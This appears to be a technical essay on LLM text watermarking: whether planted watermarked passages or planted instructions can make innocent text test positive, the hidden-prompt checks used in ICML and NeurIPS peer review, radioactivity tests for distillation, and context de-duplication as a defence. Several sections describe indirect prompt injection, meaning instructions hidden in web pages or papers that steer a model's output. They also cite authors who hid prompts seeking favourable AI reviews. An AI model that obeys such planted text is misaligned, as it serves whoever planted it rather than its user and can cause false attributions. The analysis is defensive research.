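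If the scores are roughly normally distributed, OpenAI's published 95% detection rate for 400-token psychology passages implies an average z-score of roughly 4 for passages written entirely by the watermarked model. A green-list text of that length with 60% green tokens would average 16.

When an answer quotes at length, the window hardly matters, and dilution limits the attack. If 100 of the answer's 400 tokens come from a planted passage with OpenAI's mark, the average z-score is about 1, and roughly 9% of such answers would test positive. If half of the answer is quotation, about 37% would. The journalist in the bridge example would be at serious risk only if the assistant had copied most of its answer from the planted page, or if the provider used a stronger mark. Testing the quotation separately helps the detector less than it would with a strong mark, because the average z-score for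 those 100 tokens would be only about 2.

An answer that paraphrases the planted page is unlikely to test positive by itself. Even if a model followed the page sentence by sentence and changed only one word in four, OpenAI's test with synonyms suggests a detection rate of about 17%. That test used texts with no unmarked words around them, and answers usually depart further from their sources. WARD's averages were below 3 in almost every setting, even with a shorter window and a stronger mark, and the rerun with GPT-5-mini suggests even less transfer.

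A pooled test can pick up both kinds of answer, but the planter is in a much worse position than the owner of a collection. In the WARD experiments, the owner asked one question about each of 200 marked documents. Users of a search assistant ask whatever they like, and few of their questions will lead it to a planted page. Jovanović and colleagues tested a mild version of this problem by leaving most of the owner's documents out of the index. WARD still worked with only a fifth of them indexed when the model was Llama with the plain prompt, but it began to make mistakes with GPT-3.5 and the prompt against copying.

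The number of answers needed grows with the square of this dilution. In WARD's weakest setting, the average z-score is 0.45 per answer, so about 80 answers are enough to reach a combined z-score of 4, which agrees with the number of questions needed in the experiments. If only one answer in ten had drawn on a marked document, it would have taken about 8,000 answers.

With a watermark like OpenAI's, 16 answers that each quote 100 marked tokens would be enough for detection. If only one answer in a hundred contained such a quotation, the pool would need 160,000 answers, including 1,600 with quotations. As in any pooled test, the quotations would have to differ. Different questions about one document bring out different sequences, and in WARD, asking four questions per document worked nearly as well as using four times as many documents. But with 50 questions per document, only about half as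 many tokens were usable as with fresh documents.

One planted page would soon add no new sequences. To make a whole product fail a pooled test, someone would have to place hundreds of marked passages where the product often reads them.

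## Can a planted instruction make an answer carry a mark?

A document with no watermarked prose can still cause a positive result if it contains an instruction for any model reading it to write in a way that a particular test detects. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, in which the model treats text in a document as if it were a request from its user. An instruction can be much shorter than a planted passage, so a complete one can fit in a 25-word search snippet, which is too short to carry a detectable watermark into an answer.

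Planted instructions can produce several simple kinds of mark, and in 2026 a large machine-learning conference rejected 497 papers because of one of them. The instructions can't produce the watermarks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google use.

### Marks that a prompt can induce

*In-Context Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) calls a mark of this kind an in-context watermark. Whoever writes the instruction picks a secret, such as a set of letters, and later tests texts for it, without involving the model's owner. In one experiment, the researchers hid instructions in research papers and asked two OpenAI models to review the papers. The table gives the share of reviews in which the researchers detected the mark, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

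| Mark | What the detector measures | GPT-4o-mini | o3-mini | o3-mini, after a paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An invisible character after every word | Share of words followed by the character | 71% | 100% | 1% |
| Words that begin with chosen letters | Excess over their share in ordinary English | under 1% | 91% | 11% |
| Words from a chosen list | Excess over the share expected by chance | 5% | 97% | 56% |
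| Sentences whose first letters follow a secret string | Match with the string, compared with random sequences of the text's own initials | under 1% | 98% | 45% |

The tests for letters and words use the same z-score as a green-list test, except that the favoured set never changes. The letter test used half the alphabet, and the word test used 2,171 verbs, adjectives and adverbs. That word list was too long to hide in a paper, so a model first picked the words that suited each paper's subject.

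GPT-4o-mini mostly failed to follow the harder instructions, while o3-mini, a stronger model, followed them all. Newer models still differ widely in how well they follow such instructions. In *Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) later benchmarked 14 models by putting the instruction directly into the prompt. These are some of the models' detection rates, again at 1% false positives.

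| Model | Chosen first letters of words | Secret string in first letters of sentences | Tokens from a fixed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 100% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 100% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 98% | 2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 26% | 99% | 12% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4% | 25% | 2% |

A high rate can come with less readable prose. When Gemini 3 Pro favoured the chosen letters, the perplexity of its text, a measure of how hard the text is for another model to predict, was roughly ten times that of the other models. An editor might notice something odd about such an answer before anyone tested it.

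### Hidden marks in peer review

The best-studied use of these marks is in peer review. A conference can't see whether a reviewer has given a confidential paper to a chatbot, but it controls the file the reviewer receives. Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*, hid instructions in papers and tried three marks: an invented citation, a set opening phrase and a rare technical term. With the simplest way of hiding the text, the citation appeared in 95–100% of the reviews, the opening phrase in 80–96% and the technical term in 45–95%, depending on the model.

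When another model paraphrased the marked reviews, the exact opening phrase always disappeared, but 94–100% of the citations remained. A paraphrase usually keeps names and dates, so a citation used as a mark can survive a paraphrase that would remove a token-level watermark.

A reviewer might also use the planted words by coincidence. Rao and colleagues control this risk by drawing each paper's mark at random from a large set. Reviews from ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference, contained an average of 4.7 terms from a set of 1,000 technical terms. If the mark were drawn from that set, an innocent reviewer would use the planted term in about one in 210 reviews, which would lead to about 130 false accusations across all 28,028 reviews.

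Citations are much safer because the researchers drew at random from 109,989 possible combinations of surname and year, and all the ICLR 2024 reviews together contained only about 700 of them. The chance of even one false match in the whole collection, called the family-wise error rate, is therefore at most about 700/109,989, or 0.6%. This limit holds however people write, because the random draw doesn't depend on the review.

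If the rate is too high, their method sets aside reviews that contain many candidate phrases, and phrases that occur in many reviews, before looking up which phrase was assigned to each paper. They tested it by adding 100 marked, machine-written reviews to the real ones and limiting the family-wise error rate to 1%. The method found all 100 when the mark was a citation, four when it was an opening phrase and none when it was a technical term. It flagged none of the real reviews.

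### The ICML rejections

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) used a version of this method in 2026. Some reviewers were banned from using language models. Others could use them to understand a paper or polish their own text, but not to judge the paper. For each paper, the organisers drew two phrases from a dictionary of 170,000 and hid an instruction to include both in any review (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*).

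The dictionary allows about 14 billion pairs of phrases. If a person's review contains eight of the phrases, it contains 28 pairs, and 53,000 such reviews would contain about 1.5 million. The chance that any review contains its paper's pair would then be about 1 in 10,000. The organisers report the same family-wise error rate for the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban.

The test flagged 795 of these reviews, by 506 people. Someone checked each flagged review by hand, partly to make sure the reviewer wasn't just reporting the hidden text. The organisers deleted the flagged reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had more than half of their reviews flagged. They also rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of the 506 reviewers, who had been required to review in order to submit their own work. Some reviewers wrote in to admit the violation.

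Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) report in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* that the same test flagged about 2.9% of the roughly 34,000 reviews under the looser rule. The organisers punished nobody for these. Reviewers in this group were allowed to give a paper to a model while polishing their text, so the phrases proved misconduct only under the ban, where any use of a model broke the rule.

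Agarwal and colleagues claim only that a flagged reviewer used a language model at some point. A commentary, *AI's latest casualty peer review and how to prevent more*, goes further and suggests that the 51 removed reviewers had effectively let a chatbot do their thinking. That may be true of many of them, but someone who wrote a critical review and then gave it to a model with the paper attached, asking only for better English, could have ended up with the same two phrases.

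A negative result was even less informative. The test flagged only 1.5% of the reviews, but in an anonymous survey 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model, and the survey excluded those the organisers had caught. In trials before the submission deadline, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, so failures to follow it explain little of this gap. The test can't detect a reviewer who rewrites the model's text or never uploads the file.

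NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, also hid instructions in its papers in 2026, and some reviewers objected. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Sören Auer, who wrote that such a trap "corrodes the relationship the whole system depends on". Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort and is one of Rao's co-authors, replied that researchers had overwhelmingly supported it.

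Sara Atito, another reviewer, found the same prompt in all four papers she was reviewing. If NeurIPS also used the same phrases in every paper, the ICML error rate wouldn't apply. A reviewer who habitually writes one of those phrases could test positive repeatedly. Random selection of phrases is meant to prevent this.

Auer found a hidden prompt in the first of the eight papers he was reviewing, assumed its authors had put it there and initially rejected the paper. He withdrew the objection after finding a prompt in a second paper and reading about others online. The NeurIPS organisers say they have told reviewers who noticed the prompts not to penalise the papers.

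### When someone else plants the instruction

Auer's first guess was reasonable, because authors do hide instructions in papers. In November 2026, the publisher Taylor & Francis retracted a paper after its authors confirmed that they had hidden instructions for an AI reviewer in it, according to *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (Tomorrow's Publisher, 2026). Those instructions apparently asked for a favourable verdict, but an author could ask for a mark in the same way.

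Liu and colleagues warn that authors might do this to make unfavourable reviews look AI-generated. An author could plant an unusual phrase, find it in a harsh review and show it to the organisers. The phrase would be evidence that a model had read the paper, but it wouldn't show whether the model wrote the criticism. It would count as evidence only if the author had registered it before the review arrived, because an author who picks the phrase afterwards can find a "match" in any review.

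Anyone who supplies a document can plant a mark. In *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026), a teacher plants one to catch students who paste an assignment into a chatbot. *SemTrace* (2026) describes a mark that owners of protected documents can use without relying on unusual wording. Each part of the mark corresponds to a pair of true facts from the document, and the detector checks which of the two the answer states. A positive result can show a model's "exposure" to the document, the term used in the paper's full title.

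A planted instruction can cause a false attribution when an organisation uses an in-context watermark to identify its own system's output. Suppose a newspaper has an in-house writing assistant that marks its text by favouring words that start with certain letters, and the newspaper forbids using it for news. Liu and colleagues note that outsiders can easily infer such letters from marked text. An outsider who has done so could edit a local-history page about an old bridge to include an instruction to favour the same letters. If one of the newspaper's journalists uses a search assistant that reads the page and follows the instruction, her article may test positive for the in-house assistant even though she never used it.

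How often a search assistant would obey a planted instruction is uncertain, because the published success rates come from files that researchers gave to a model with a request for a review or an answer. A search assistant reads a web page among many other sources, and its developers may have trained it to ignore instructions in them. But models don't reliably notice hidden instructions. When Rao and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether papers contained hidden text that could influence a review, it identified the instruction in at most 19% of cases, and it sometimes followed instructions it had identified.

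### Why instructions can't reproduce a keyed watermark

To trigger Anthropic's or Google's detector this way, a planter would have to tell the model which tokens to favour, and only the key holder can work that out. The tokens to favour also change with every hash window. A vocabulary of 250,000 tokens allows about 4 × 10²¹ windows of four tokens, each with its own set of scores, so even the key holder couldn't list them all in a prompt.

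Giving the model the key wouldn't be practical either. Before each token, the model would have to calculate a hash for the candidates and adjust its choice slightly while writing sensible prose. Watermarking software does this outside the model, at the sampling step, and an instruction can't install a different sampler even though it can change what the model writes.

Current models fail at a far easier task, tested in the benchmark's last column, in which the instruction listed the favoured tokens and the list stayed the same throughout the answer. None of the 14 models produced a detectable mark in more than 12% of answers. The best AUC was 0.658, compared with 0.5 for guessing. In an earlier attempt, Liu and colleagues used a fifth of the English tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary and reached an AUC of 0.596. Models seem to have trouble working with tokens because many are only fragments of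 words.

Training largely solved this easier problem. Liu and colleagues boosted the listed tokens in one copy of a model and trained a second copy, which saw only the instruction, to imitate the first copy's probabilities. After further training by reinforcement learning, the detection rate rose from 2% to 94% for Qwen3-14B and from 1% to 92% for GPT-OSS-20B. But a planter can't train the models that read his page, and without the key he has no list to give them.

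An answer that only tries to imitate a keyed watermark is independent of the key. The detector's null hypothesis is therefore true, and the answer should test positive no more often than other unmarked text. An exception can occur if the detector counts repeated sequences more than once. An instruction that makes a model repeat itself could then produce a high score by accident, although the planter couldn't predict which repetitions would do so.

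A planted instruction could also ask the model to quote the watermarked passage at length. This would be an ordinary replay with more copying. None of these studies measured the effect of combining the two. The WARD prompt against copying shows that an instruction can affect how much of a mark survives, but that prompt came from the system's operator, and a model may give less weight to a request it finds on a web page.

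## What happens when planted text enters training data?

Developers train language models on billions of web pages, which can include planted passages. These passages can cause other people's pages to be filtered out of the training data. They can also leave a faint trace of the watermark in the new model, and the key holder could mistake that trace for proof of copying.

### Filtering marked pages out of a crawl

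Developers have good reason to limit machine-written text in their training data. When several generations of models train on the output of earlier ones, they reinforce earlier errors and their writing becomes less varied, a decline called model collapse. A company could use a watermark to recognise its own output and exclude it from training. The TextSeal paper by Sander and colleagues lists "preventing self-training on generated data" among the uses of watermarking, and *BitMark for Infinity* (Kerner, Meintz and colleagues, 2025) proposes an image watermark for the same purpose.

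No developer appears to have said publicly that it filters training text this way. Anthropic doesn't mention training data in its explanation of Claude's watermark. Some published methods for avoiding model collapse don't need a watermark. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, trained a detector to recognise machine-written text and used its results to decide how often each text should appear in training. *No Model Required* (2026) describes a filter that uses repeated sequences to estimate how predictable a text is. After six generations of training, the output of the model trained on filtered text had 42% more distinct three-token sequences than that of the model trained on unfiltered text.

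Suppose a developer did filter on watermarks, and the local-history page about the old bridge has 2,000 tokens, including comments. If 60% of the marked tokens were green, 222 of them in the comments would bring the page to z = 4. A filter could also use a much looser threshold than a test that might ruin someone's reputation, because wrongly discarding a page does the developer very little harm. At a false-positive rate of 1%, 129 marked tokens, or about 100 words, would be enough to get the page discarded.

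Planted sentences in the article itself have the same effect, and they remain even if the developer removes comments before testing. A volunteer who asks Claude to rewrite one section of a wiki article could accidentally get the whole article excluded. A site owner who objects to AI training might also plant marked text on their own pages.

Planted text could get clean text removed more easily if the developer filtered whole sites. If a site has 1,000 pages of 2,000 tokens each, and the developer tests them together and drops the site when its z-score reaches 4, about 7,000 different marked tokens, or 0.35% of the text, are enough to get the whole site dropped.

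The damage would be limited, because testing billions of pages requires the key or unlimited use of the detector. Planted Claude text could get the bridge page excluded from Anthropic's training data, but Google and OpenAI could not run the same filter. A developer could also remove only the marked passage, so the page's author would lose at most a few words.

### How a model picks up a watermark

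A model that trains on marked text can acquire radioactivity, the trace that DITTO uses for forging. Say the hash window is two tokens long, and after "the old" the key favours "stone" but not "narrow". Marked text then contains "the old stone" more often than unmarked text does, and a model that trains on it becomes slightly more likely to write "stone" there. The model doesn't learn from this which tokens the key favours after other windows. The ordinary detector works poorly on the model's output because many of the windows in that output never occurred in the marked training text.

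Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, developed more sensitive tests. They had Llama-2-chat-7B write 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens in all, with and without a green-list watermark. The window was two tokens long. They then fine-tuned Llama-1-7B on mixtures in which between none and all of the pairs were marked. (Fine-tuning is further training on a relatively small set of examples, after a model has learned from a huge collection of general text.)

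A tester who has the fine-tuned model's weights can feed the model marked text and record which token it would choose next at each position. The marked text recreates the contexts in which the model is most likely to have learned the key's preferences. With 5% of the training pairs marked, 225,000 such predictions gave a p-value below 10⁻⁵, even though the tester had none of the training text.

Testing through an API, where the tester sees only the model's answers, was less effective. The researchers scored 600,000 tokens, from roughly 10,000 requests, and at least 10% of the training data had to be marked to reach the same p-value. When the tester had kept the marked texts used in training, the p-value was below 10⁻³⁰ with access to the model's weights and below 10⁻¹⁰ through the API, even with only 1% of the data marked. In every version of the test, the tester has to leave out sequences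 that the model could have copied from the prompt.

The trace was much weaker with a longer window. In a separate experiment, all the training text was marked and the API test scored 30,000 tokens. The typical p-value for a green-list watermark was about 10⁻⁴⁴ with a one-token window, 10⁻¹⁰ with two tokens and 0.04 with four. Longer sequences recur less often, so the model has fewer chances to learn what follows them. If Claude's window is four words long, as Raschka says, its watermark should be hard to detect this way.

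### Newer tests for distillation

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers so that it gains some of the stronger model's abilities. Companies routinely distill their own models, but Anthropic accuses rivals of illicitly distilling Claude. In the TextSeal paper, Sander and colleagues tested whether watermarks can expose distillation. They trained a student, a Qwen model with three billion parameters, on about 2,000 solutions to mathematics problems written by a DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters.

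TextSeal, Gumbel-max and SynthID-Text, all with three-token windows, each left a clear trace in student models trained on watermarked solutions. TextSeal's p-value was 4 × 10⁻¹¹⁰ with the best scoring method. But the conditions were ideal for the tester, who had the students' weights and the training solutions, all of them marked. The students trained on marked solutions answered 75–80% of a set of school mathematics problems correctly, compared with 75.5% for the one trained on unmarked solutions. A developer would therefore not notice from a model's performance that its training data was marked.

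A company under suspicion may refuse to hand over its model's weights. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces a more sensitive test that needs only the suspect model's answers. To compare sets of texts, the tester calculates the direction in which training on each set would push the parameters of a small separate model, called a probe. The tester does this for the suspect's answers, for text generated by the teacher (the model allegedly copied) with its real key, and for text generated by the teacher with each of 999 decoy keys.

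The tester then removes the directions that 43 unmarked models share, which mostly reflect the subject and format of the answers. If the real key's direction is closer to the suspect's direction than any of the 999 decoys, the p-value is 1 in 1,000.

For each window length, Chang and colleagues trained 1,200 students from 24 starting models. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, their test detected 79% of the students with a one-token window and 45% with a three-token window. The API test from 2024 detected 29% and 1%, respectively. In a smaller experiment with SynthID-Text and a three-token window, their test detected 78%.

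These student models, too, had learned only from marked text. When Chang and colleagues mixed in unmarked text from the same teacher, the results depended heavily on the share of marked text.

| Test | Tester's access | Marked share of fine-tuning data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sander and colleagues, 2024 | Weights | 5% | p below 10⁻⁵ |
| Sander and colleagues, 2024 | API | 10% | p below 10⁻⁵ |
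| TextSeal (Sander and colleagues) | Weights and training texts | 100% | p = 4 × 10⁻¹¹⁰ |
| Chang and colleagues | API | 10% or less | No better than chance |
| Chang and colleagues | API | 75% | Over 90% caught at a 1% false-positive rate |

The two API results at 10% differ partly because Chang and colleagues used a longer window and only 1,900 training texts, compared with 100,000 in the 2024 study. When they ran the 2024 test on their own student models, it caught at most 2%, whatever share of the training text was marked. There is thus no fixed share at which a watermark becomes detectable.

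The test also detects a watermark only on the subject in which the student model learned it. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it identified 83% of the models trained on mathematics when using mathematics questions, but only 1% when using general chat.

The test's false-positive rate varies from key to key. Chang and colleagues checked 1,000 keys against models that had not been trained on the marked text. At a nominal rate of 5%, the median key had a false-positive rate of 4.3%, but the worst had a rate of 26%. Some of this spread is due to chance, since with so few models the worst of 1,000 keys would have had a rate of around 13.5% even if the test were perfect. But a company that happened to use a bad key could raise false alarms about several innocent competitors.

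A student model can pick up a detectable mark without training on the teacher's text. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) trains a student only on the scores another model gives its answers, and the mark appears in both the form of those answers and the way the student solves problems. Planting text on web pages wouldn't reproduce those scores.

### A positive test without a copied model

A positive radioactivity test is evidence that the suspect model learned from text chosen with the key, but it doesn't show how the developer obtained that text.

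Chang and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion. They write that if a suspect model's answers depend on the key, "the dependence can only arise through the distillation path", which runs from the key through the teacher's text to the student. They assume that the developer collected this text by querying the teacher. But if the teacher were Claude, it could have written the text for someone else, who published it on a website where the developer's crawler found it. The test would correctly show that the new model had learned from Claude's text, even though the developer had never sent Claude a request.

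Marked text can reach fine-tuning data in several ways without any request from the developer. In their 2024 paper, Sander and colleagues mention crowd workers who use ChatGPT to do the tasks they are paid for. Users also donate their chatbot conversations to researchers, and if someone publishes such a collection, a developer can download thousands of marked answers at once. A malicious contributor could also add marked answers to a public dataset, hoping that a particular company will use it.

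A developer can't easily protect itself against planted text, because without its rival's key it can't find the rival's watermarked text in its own data. It could remove everything that looks machine-written, but it would lose much useful text. It could also have another model rewrite the data before training, which Chang and colleagues found makes the watermark harder to detect in the trained model's answers. But a company that had secretly copied a rival's model would also rewrite its data to hide the copying, so the rewriting could look suspicious.

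The main public accusations of distillation so far don't appear to have involved watermarks. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three AI companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). According to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek*, Anthropic reported in September that a still larger campaign had run from May to July. Anthropic began marking Claude's text only in August. Account records are also better evidence of who queried Claude, which a watermark in the finished model can't show.

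### Could planted text reach the needed share?

One person with a Claude account could generate enough text to make up 5% of a fine-tuning dataset the size of the one in the 2024 experiments, where that share was about 5,000 question-and-answer pairs, or 700,000 tokens. Getting the text into the right dataset is harder, since scattered comments on web pages rarely become question-and-answer pairs. Someone who contributes directly to a public dataset, or answers questions on a forum that developers use as a source, has a much better chance. However, the test in *Watermark Basins* would reliably catch a developer only if about three-quarters of the developer's fine-tuning data came from marked text.

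None of these experiments covers pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, so any estimate has to start from the fine-tuning results. A large pre-training collection contains trillions of tokens. If it contains ten trillion, 5% is 500 billion tokens, or nearly four billion comments of 100 words each. Generating that much text would cost $5 million at $10 per million tokens, and the planter would still have to get it published and crawled, and get it past the developer's filters for duplicates and spam.

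A smaller marked share could still produce a positive test if the tester examined more tokens. If the trace is proportional to the marked share, the number of tokens needed grows with the inverse square of that share, as in any pooled test. The 2024 test needed 225,000 predictions at 5%, so it would need about 5.6 million at 1% and 560 million at 0.1%. Even 0.1% of the collection is ten billion tokens. A planter who placed 750,000 comments of 100 words would reach only 0.001%, and the test would then need more than five trillion predictions. Planting on the open web is therefore very unlikely to make a pre-trained model test positive.

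Ordinary publication of watermarked text could put the mark in a much higher share of training data. By current estimates, AI is involved in about a third of recent web pages. If one company's mark is eventually on a quarter of this text, and recent pages make up half of a crawl, about 4% of the crawl would carry the mark. By the same scaling, a tester with the weights would need about 350,000 predictions, and one using an API would need to score 3.75 million tokens. Several companies' marks can't be added together to reach this share, because each company tests only for its own key.

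These figures probably overstate the risk for a watermark like Claude's, since the 2024 tests used a two-token window. Later training can also weaken the trace. When Sander and colleagues fine-tuned a model again on human-written text, the p-value rose from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, further training on unmarked examples reduced the API test's detection rate to 1–4% with a three-token window, at a false-positive rate of 1%, although reinforcement learning left it above 90%. A trace from pre-training would have to survive all later fine-tuning. But a pre-training collection with even 1% marked text contains thousands of times as many marked tokens as the whole 2024 dataset, so training would expose the model to many more of the key's preferences.

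## Can a detector discount text that was already in the context?

A detector can exclude from its score any token sequence that was already in the model's context. This method, called context de-duplication, removes nearly all of the watermark signal that a copied passage adds to an answer. It requires both the watermark key and the context, but in this attack one company holds the key and another holds the context. Someone who has only the finished text can look for the marked passage and try to trace it to a source, but this is slower and less certain.

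### Why each sequence should count only once

A token that follows the same hash window always gets the same score, so repeated text breaks the test's assumption that scores are independent. Suppose an unmarked text has 256 tokens, γ is 0.25, and one sequence occurs 40 times, perhaps because every row of a table begins the same way. One key in four makes that sequence green. With such a key, the repeats add 40 green tokens and the rest of the text adds about 54, which gives a z-score of 4.3. Allowing for chance variation in the rest, a detector with a threshold of 4 would flag this text under about one key in six, compared with three in 100,000 if the scores were independent.

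Kirchenbauer and colleagues point out that if "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a person who writes "Barack Obama" often enough could test positive. Their counting rule leaves every occurrence after the first out of both the green count and the total number of tokens tested. This can also make the detector more sensitive, since repeated sequences are usually predictable and carry little of the watermark.

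Fernandez and colleagues compared two versions of the rule. The first skips a token if its window has occurred before. The second skips it only if the window and the token have occurred together, so it scores more tokens and detects more marked text. They used the second version in their corrected Wikipedia tests, where only schemes with no window still had a slightly high false-positive rate. Longer windows also reduce the problem, but without the rule they would need to be far longer than eight tokens, and a watermark with such long windows would not survive much editing.

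### Extending the rule to what the model has read

Counting each sequence once doesn't help against a planted passage, because the passage may contain hundreds of different marked sequences. To discount such a passage, the detector must also meet the second condition of a result that Sander and colleagues proved in their 2024 study of radioactivity.

Call each scored item xᵢ. It consists of a token and the h tokens before it. Call everything the model had read before that point cᵢ. The result, Proposition 1, has two conditions:

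1. All the xᵢ are different from one another.
2. No xᵢ occurs in its own context cᵢ.

If both conditions hold and the model was not trained on text marked with the key, the number of green tokens among N scored items follows a binomial distribution with parameters N and γ, so the p-value is exact. The first condition makes the scores independent. The second excludes sequences that the model could have copied from marked text, so each remaining sequence is green with probability γ. The proof assumes an ideal hash function, under which the color of one sequence is independent of the color of another.

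Sander and colleagues needed the second condition because they were prompting a suspect model with watermarked text. If a prompt asks a model to repeat a watermarked sentence, the answer will contain the watermark regardless of the model's training data. They consider the condition unnecessary in ordinary detection, where "the prompt used to generate text is assumed not to be watermarked". That assumption is false when a model retrieves a planted page, because the retrieved text is part of the prompt.

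Their check of the rule is also one of the clearest demonstrations that marked input can cause a false attribution. They took a Llama model fine-tuned only on unmarked text, gave it marked instructions and scored about a million tokens of its answers. When they removed only repeats, the average p-value was below 10⁻³⁰. When they also ignored tokens whose window occurred in the prompt, it rose to 0.42, close to the 0.5 that a valid test should average. With γ = 0.25, a p-value of 10⁻³⁰ over a million tokens requires only about 5,000 extra green tokens, an excess of half a percentage point. The experiment therefore shows that marked input can cause a false attribution when many answers are pooled, but it is weak evidence about single answers.

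The rule they used in practice is stricter than the proposition because it drops a token whenever its window occurred in the prompt, even if the model continued differently. The proposition's looser rule should also be safe. When a watermarking sampler chooses "grey" over "overcast", "overcast" is slightly more likely than usual to have a low score after that window. If an unmarked model later writes "overcast" after the same window, that token will tend to lower the text's total score, if it has any effect.

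### The procedure and an example

A detector operator who has both the key and the context can proceed as follows.

1. Collect everything the model read before it wrote the answer, including the system prompt, the user's question, retrieved passages and tool responses. Split this text into tokens with the tokenizer that the detector uses.
2. Enter every sequence of h + 1 tokens from this text in a record. Sander and colleagues call the record a tape.
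3. Go through the answer one token at a time, and look up the sequence formed by each token and its window.
4. If the sequence is in the record, skip it. If it is new, score the token and add the sequence to the record.
5. Calculate the p-value from the scored tokens alone.

The work is light. A context of 200,000 tokens produces at most 200,000 entries, and a computer can look them up almost instantly.

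Suppose an unmarked search assistant writes a 400-token answer about the old bridge and quotes runs of 60, 45 and 30 tokens from the planted page. The window is four tokens long, so the first four tokens of each run lose their original scores and the other 123 copied tokens keep theirs. If 60% of those 123 tokens are green, they add about 74 to the green count. The remaining 277 tokens add about 69, the number expected by chance. The total is 143, compared with 100 expected by chance for the whole answer, and the z-score is 5.0.

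With the record, the detector skips the 123 sequences that also occur on the planted page. It scores 277 tokens, of which 69 are green, and the z-score falls to about 0. If the marked model had written the whole answer at 60% green, about 166 of those 277 tokens would be green and the z-score would be 13. De-duplication therefore prevents the false detection of the unmarked assistant and still leaves a strong watermark easy to detect.

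### Who can run the test

Discounting text that was already in the context requires both the context and the watermark key. The company that runs the search assistant has the context but not Anthropic's key, and Anthropic doesn't receive another company's prompts and search results. An editor or teacher usually has neither the context nor the key. If one company did have both, the assistant would probably be using that company's own watermarked model, so there would be no false attribution to correct.

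The two companies could cooperate without sharing the whole context. The assistant's operator could check which parts of the answer match the context, since this doesn't require the watermark key, and send Anthropic the answer with a list of token positions to ignore. Anthropic would score the remaining tokens. This would require a detector that accepts such a list, agreement on how to split the text into tokens, and an operator that still has the context. Privacy rules may limit how long the operator can keep it.

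The record of what was in the context has to come from a log that the person under suspicion can't change. A student who could supply the record himself could add his essay to it. The detector would then skip every sequence and find no watermark, even if Claude had written the whole essay.

### What de-duplication misses and what it removes

Paraphrasing leaves partial matches that a record of exact sequences doesn't contain, but for most schemes this does no harm. If the page says "the old stone bridge" and the answer says "the old brick bridge", the tokens after the changed word are scored with a new window, so their scores are independent of the page's. Only exact matches keep their old scores, and the record contains those.

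In some schemes, text that only partly matches the context can still keep its watermark score. Some compute the hash from only part of the window, so two different windows can produce the same green list. The detector's record of the context must then contain the part the hash uses. In a scheme with no window, each entry in the record is a single token, so the detector would have to ignore every word that occurs anywhere in the context, and a long context would leave it almost nothing to score. With one-token windows, common pairs such as "of the" cause a milder version of the same problem. This defence works better with longer windows, because an answer shares few five-token sequences with its sources unless it copies from them.

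Even with a suitable scheme, Sander and colleagues found p-values slightly below the expected average. They suspect that shorter sequences inside the scored ones still create some dependence. Differences in formatting can also cause a detector to count copied text. A PDF file may split "rebuilt" across two lines, and a model that quotes the sentence will usually join the halves. The answer then contains several sequences that are missing from the record but may match the original marked text. An operator can reduce such errors by cleaning up the text before recording it.

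De-duplication also removes genuine evidence. Suppose someone asks Claude for an article and then asks it to shorten the result. By the second request, the first draft is part of the context, so the detector skips every sentence that Claude kept. If 300 of the final version's 400 tokens come from the draft, about 100 remain to be scored. These give a z-score of 8 with a strong mark at 60% green, but only about 2 with a mark as weak as OpenAI's. The operator can avoid this loss by keeping the model's own earlier answers out of the record, provided the log distinguishes them from outside text.

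Sander and colleagues call their test "sub-optimal" for a similar reason, since it discards tokens that might carry a signal. They accept this because the resulting p-values are sound. In a university misconduct case, a missed detection is usually less serious than a false one. A company looking for evidence of large-scale misuse might prefer to see the scores both with and without the copied sequences, since a large gap between them would point to copying.

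### Masking repeated windows as the model writes

Some watermarking samplers keep a similar record while they generate text, mainly to protect its quality. If a window recurs within an answer, the key assigns every candidate token the same number as before. With Gumbel-max sampling, the model then tends to produce the same token again, and the text can get stuck in a loop.

SynthID-Text, described in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, avoids this with repeated-context masking. The sampler applies the watermark when a window first occurs in an answer and samples normally if it occurs again. This maintains text quality but weakens the watermark, according to *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025). Skipping the masked tokens doesn't weaken detection. In the combined robust and fragile design of *Tracing Provenance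 and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks*, the sampler and the detector skip them in the same way.

Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, points out that the reference code for SynthID-Text starts each answer with an empty record of the windows already seen. The sampler therefore treats a window copied from the prompt as new and applies the watermark after it. Desyatirikov built a variant whose record starts with the windows in the prompt, and notes that it avoids marking a user's copied text as the model's own.

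He tested the variant by asking a small Qwen model to copy a sentence ending in a run of digits and then add one of four fruits. A watermark makes the choice of fruit depend on the digits in the same way across differently worded sentences, and his statistic measures this dependence on a scale up to 10. The ordinary version of SynthID-Text scored 9, while the unmarked model and the variant both scored 1. The variant's watermark was still active when a larger Qwen model had to assemble a four-digit number itself instead of copying it. In that test, the variant scored 9, the ordinary version 10 and the unmarked model 2.

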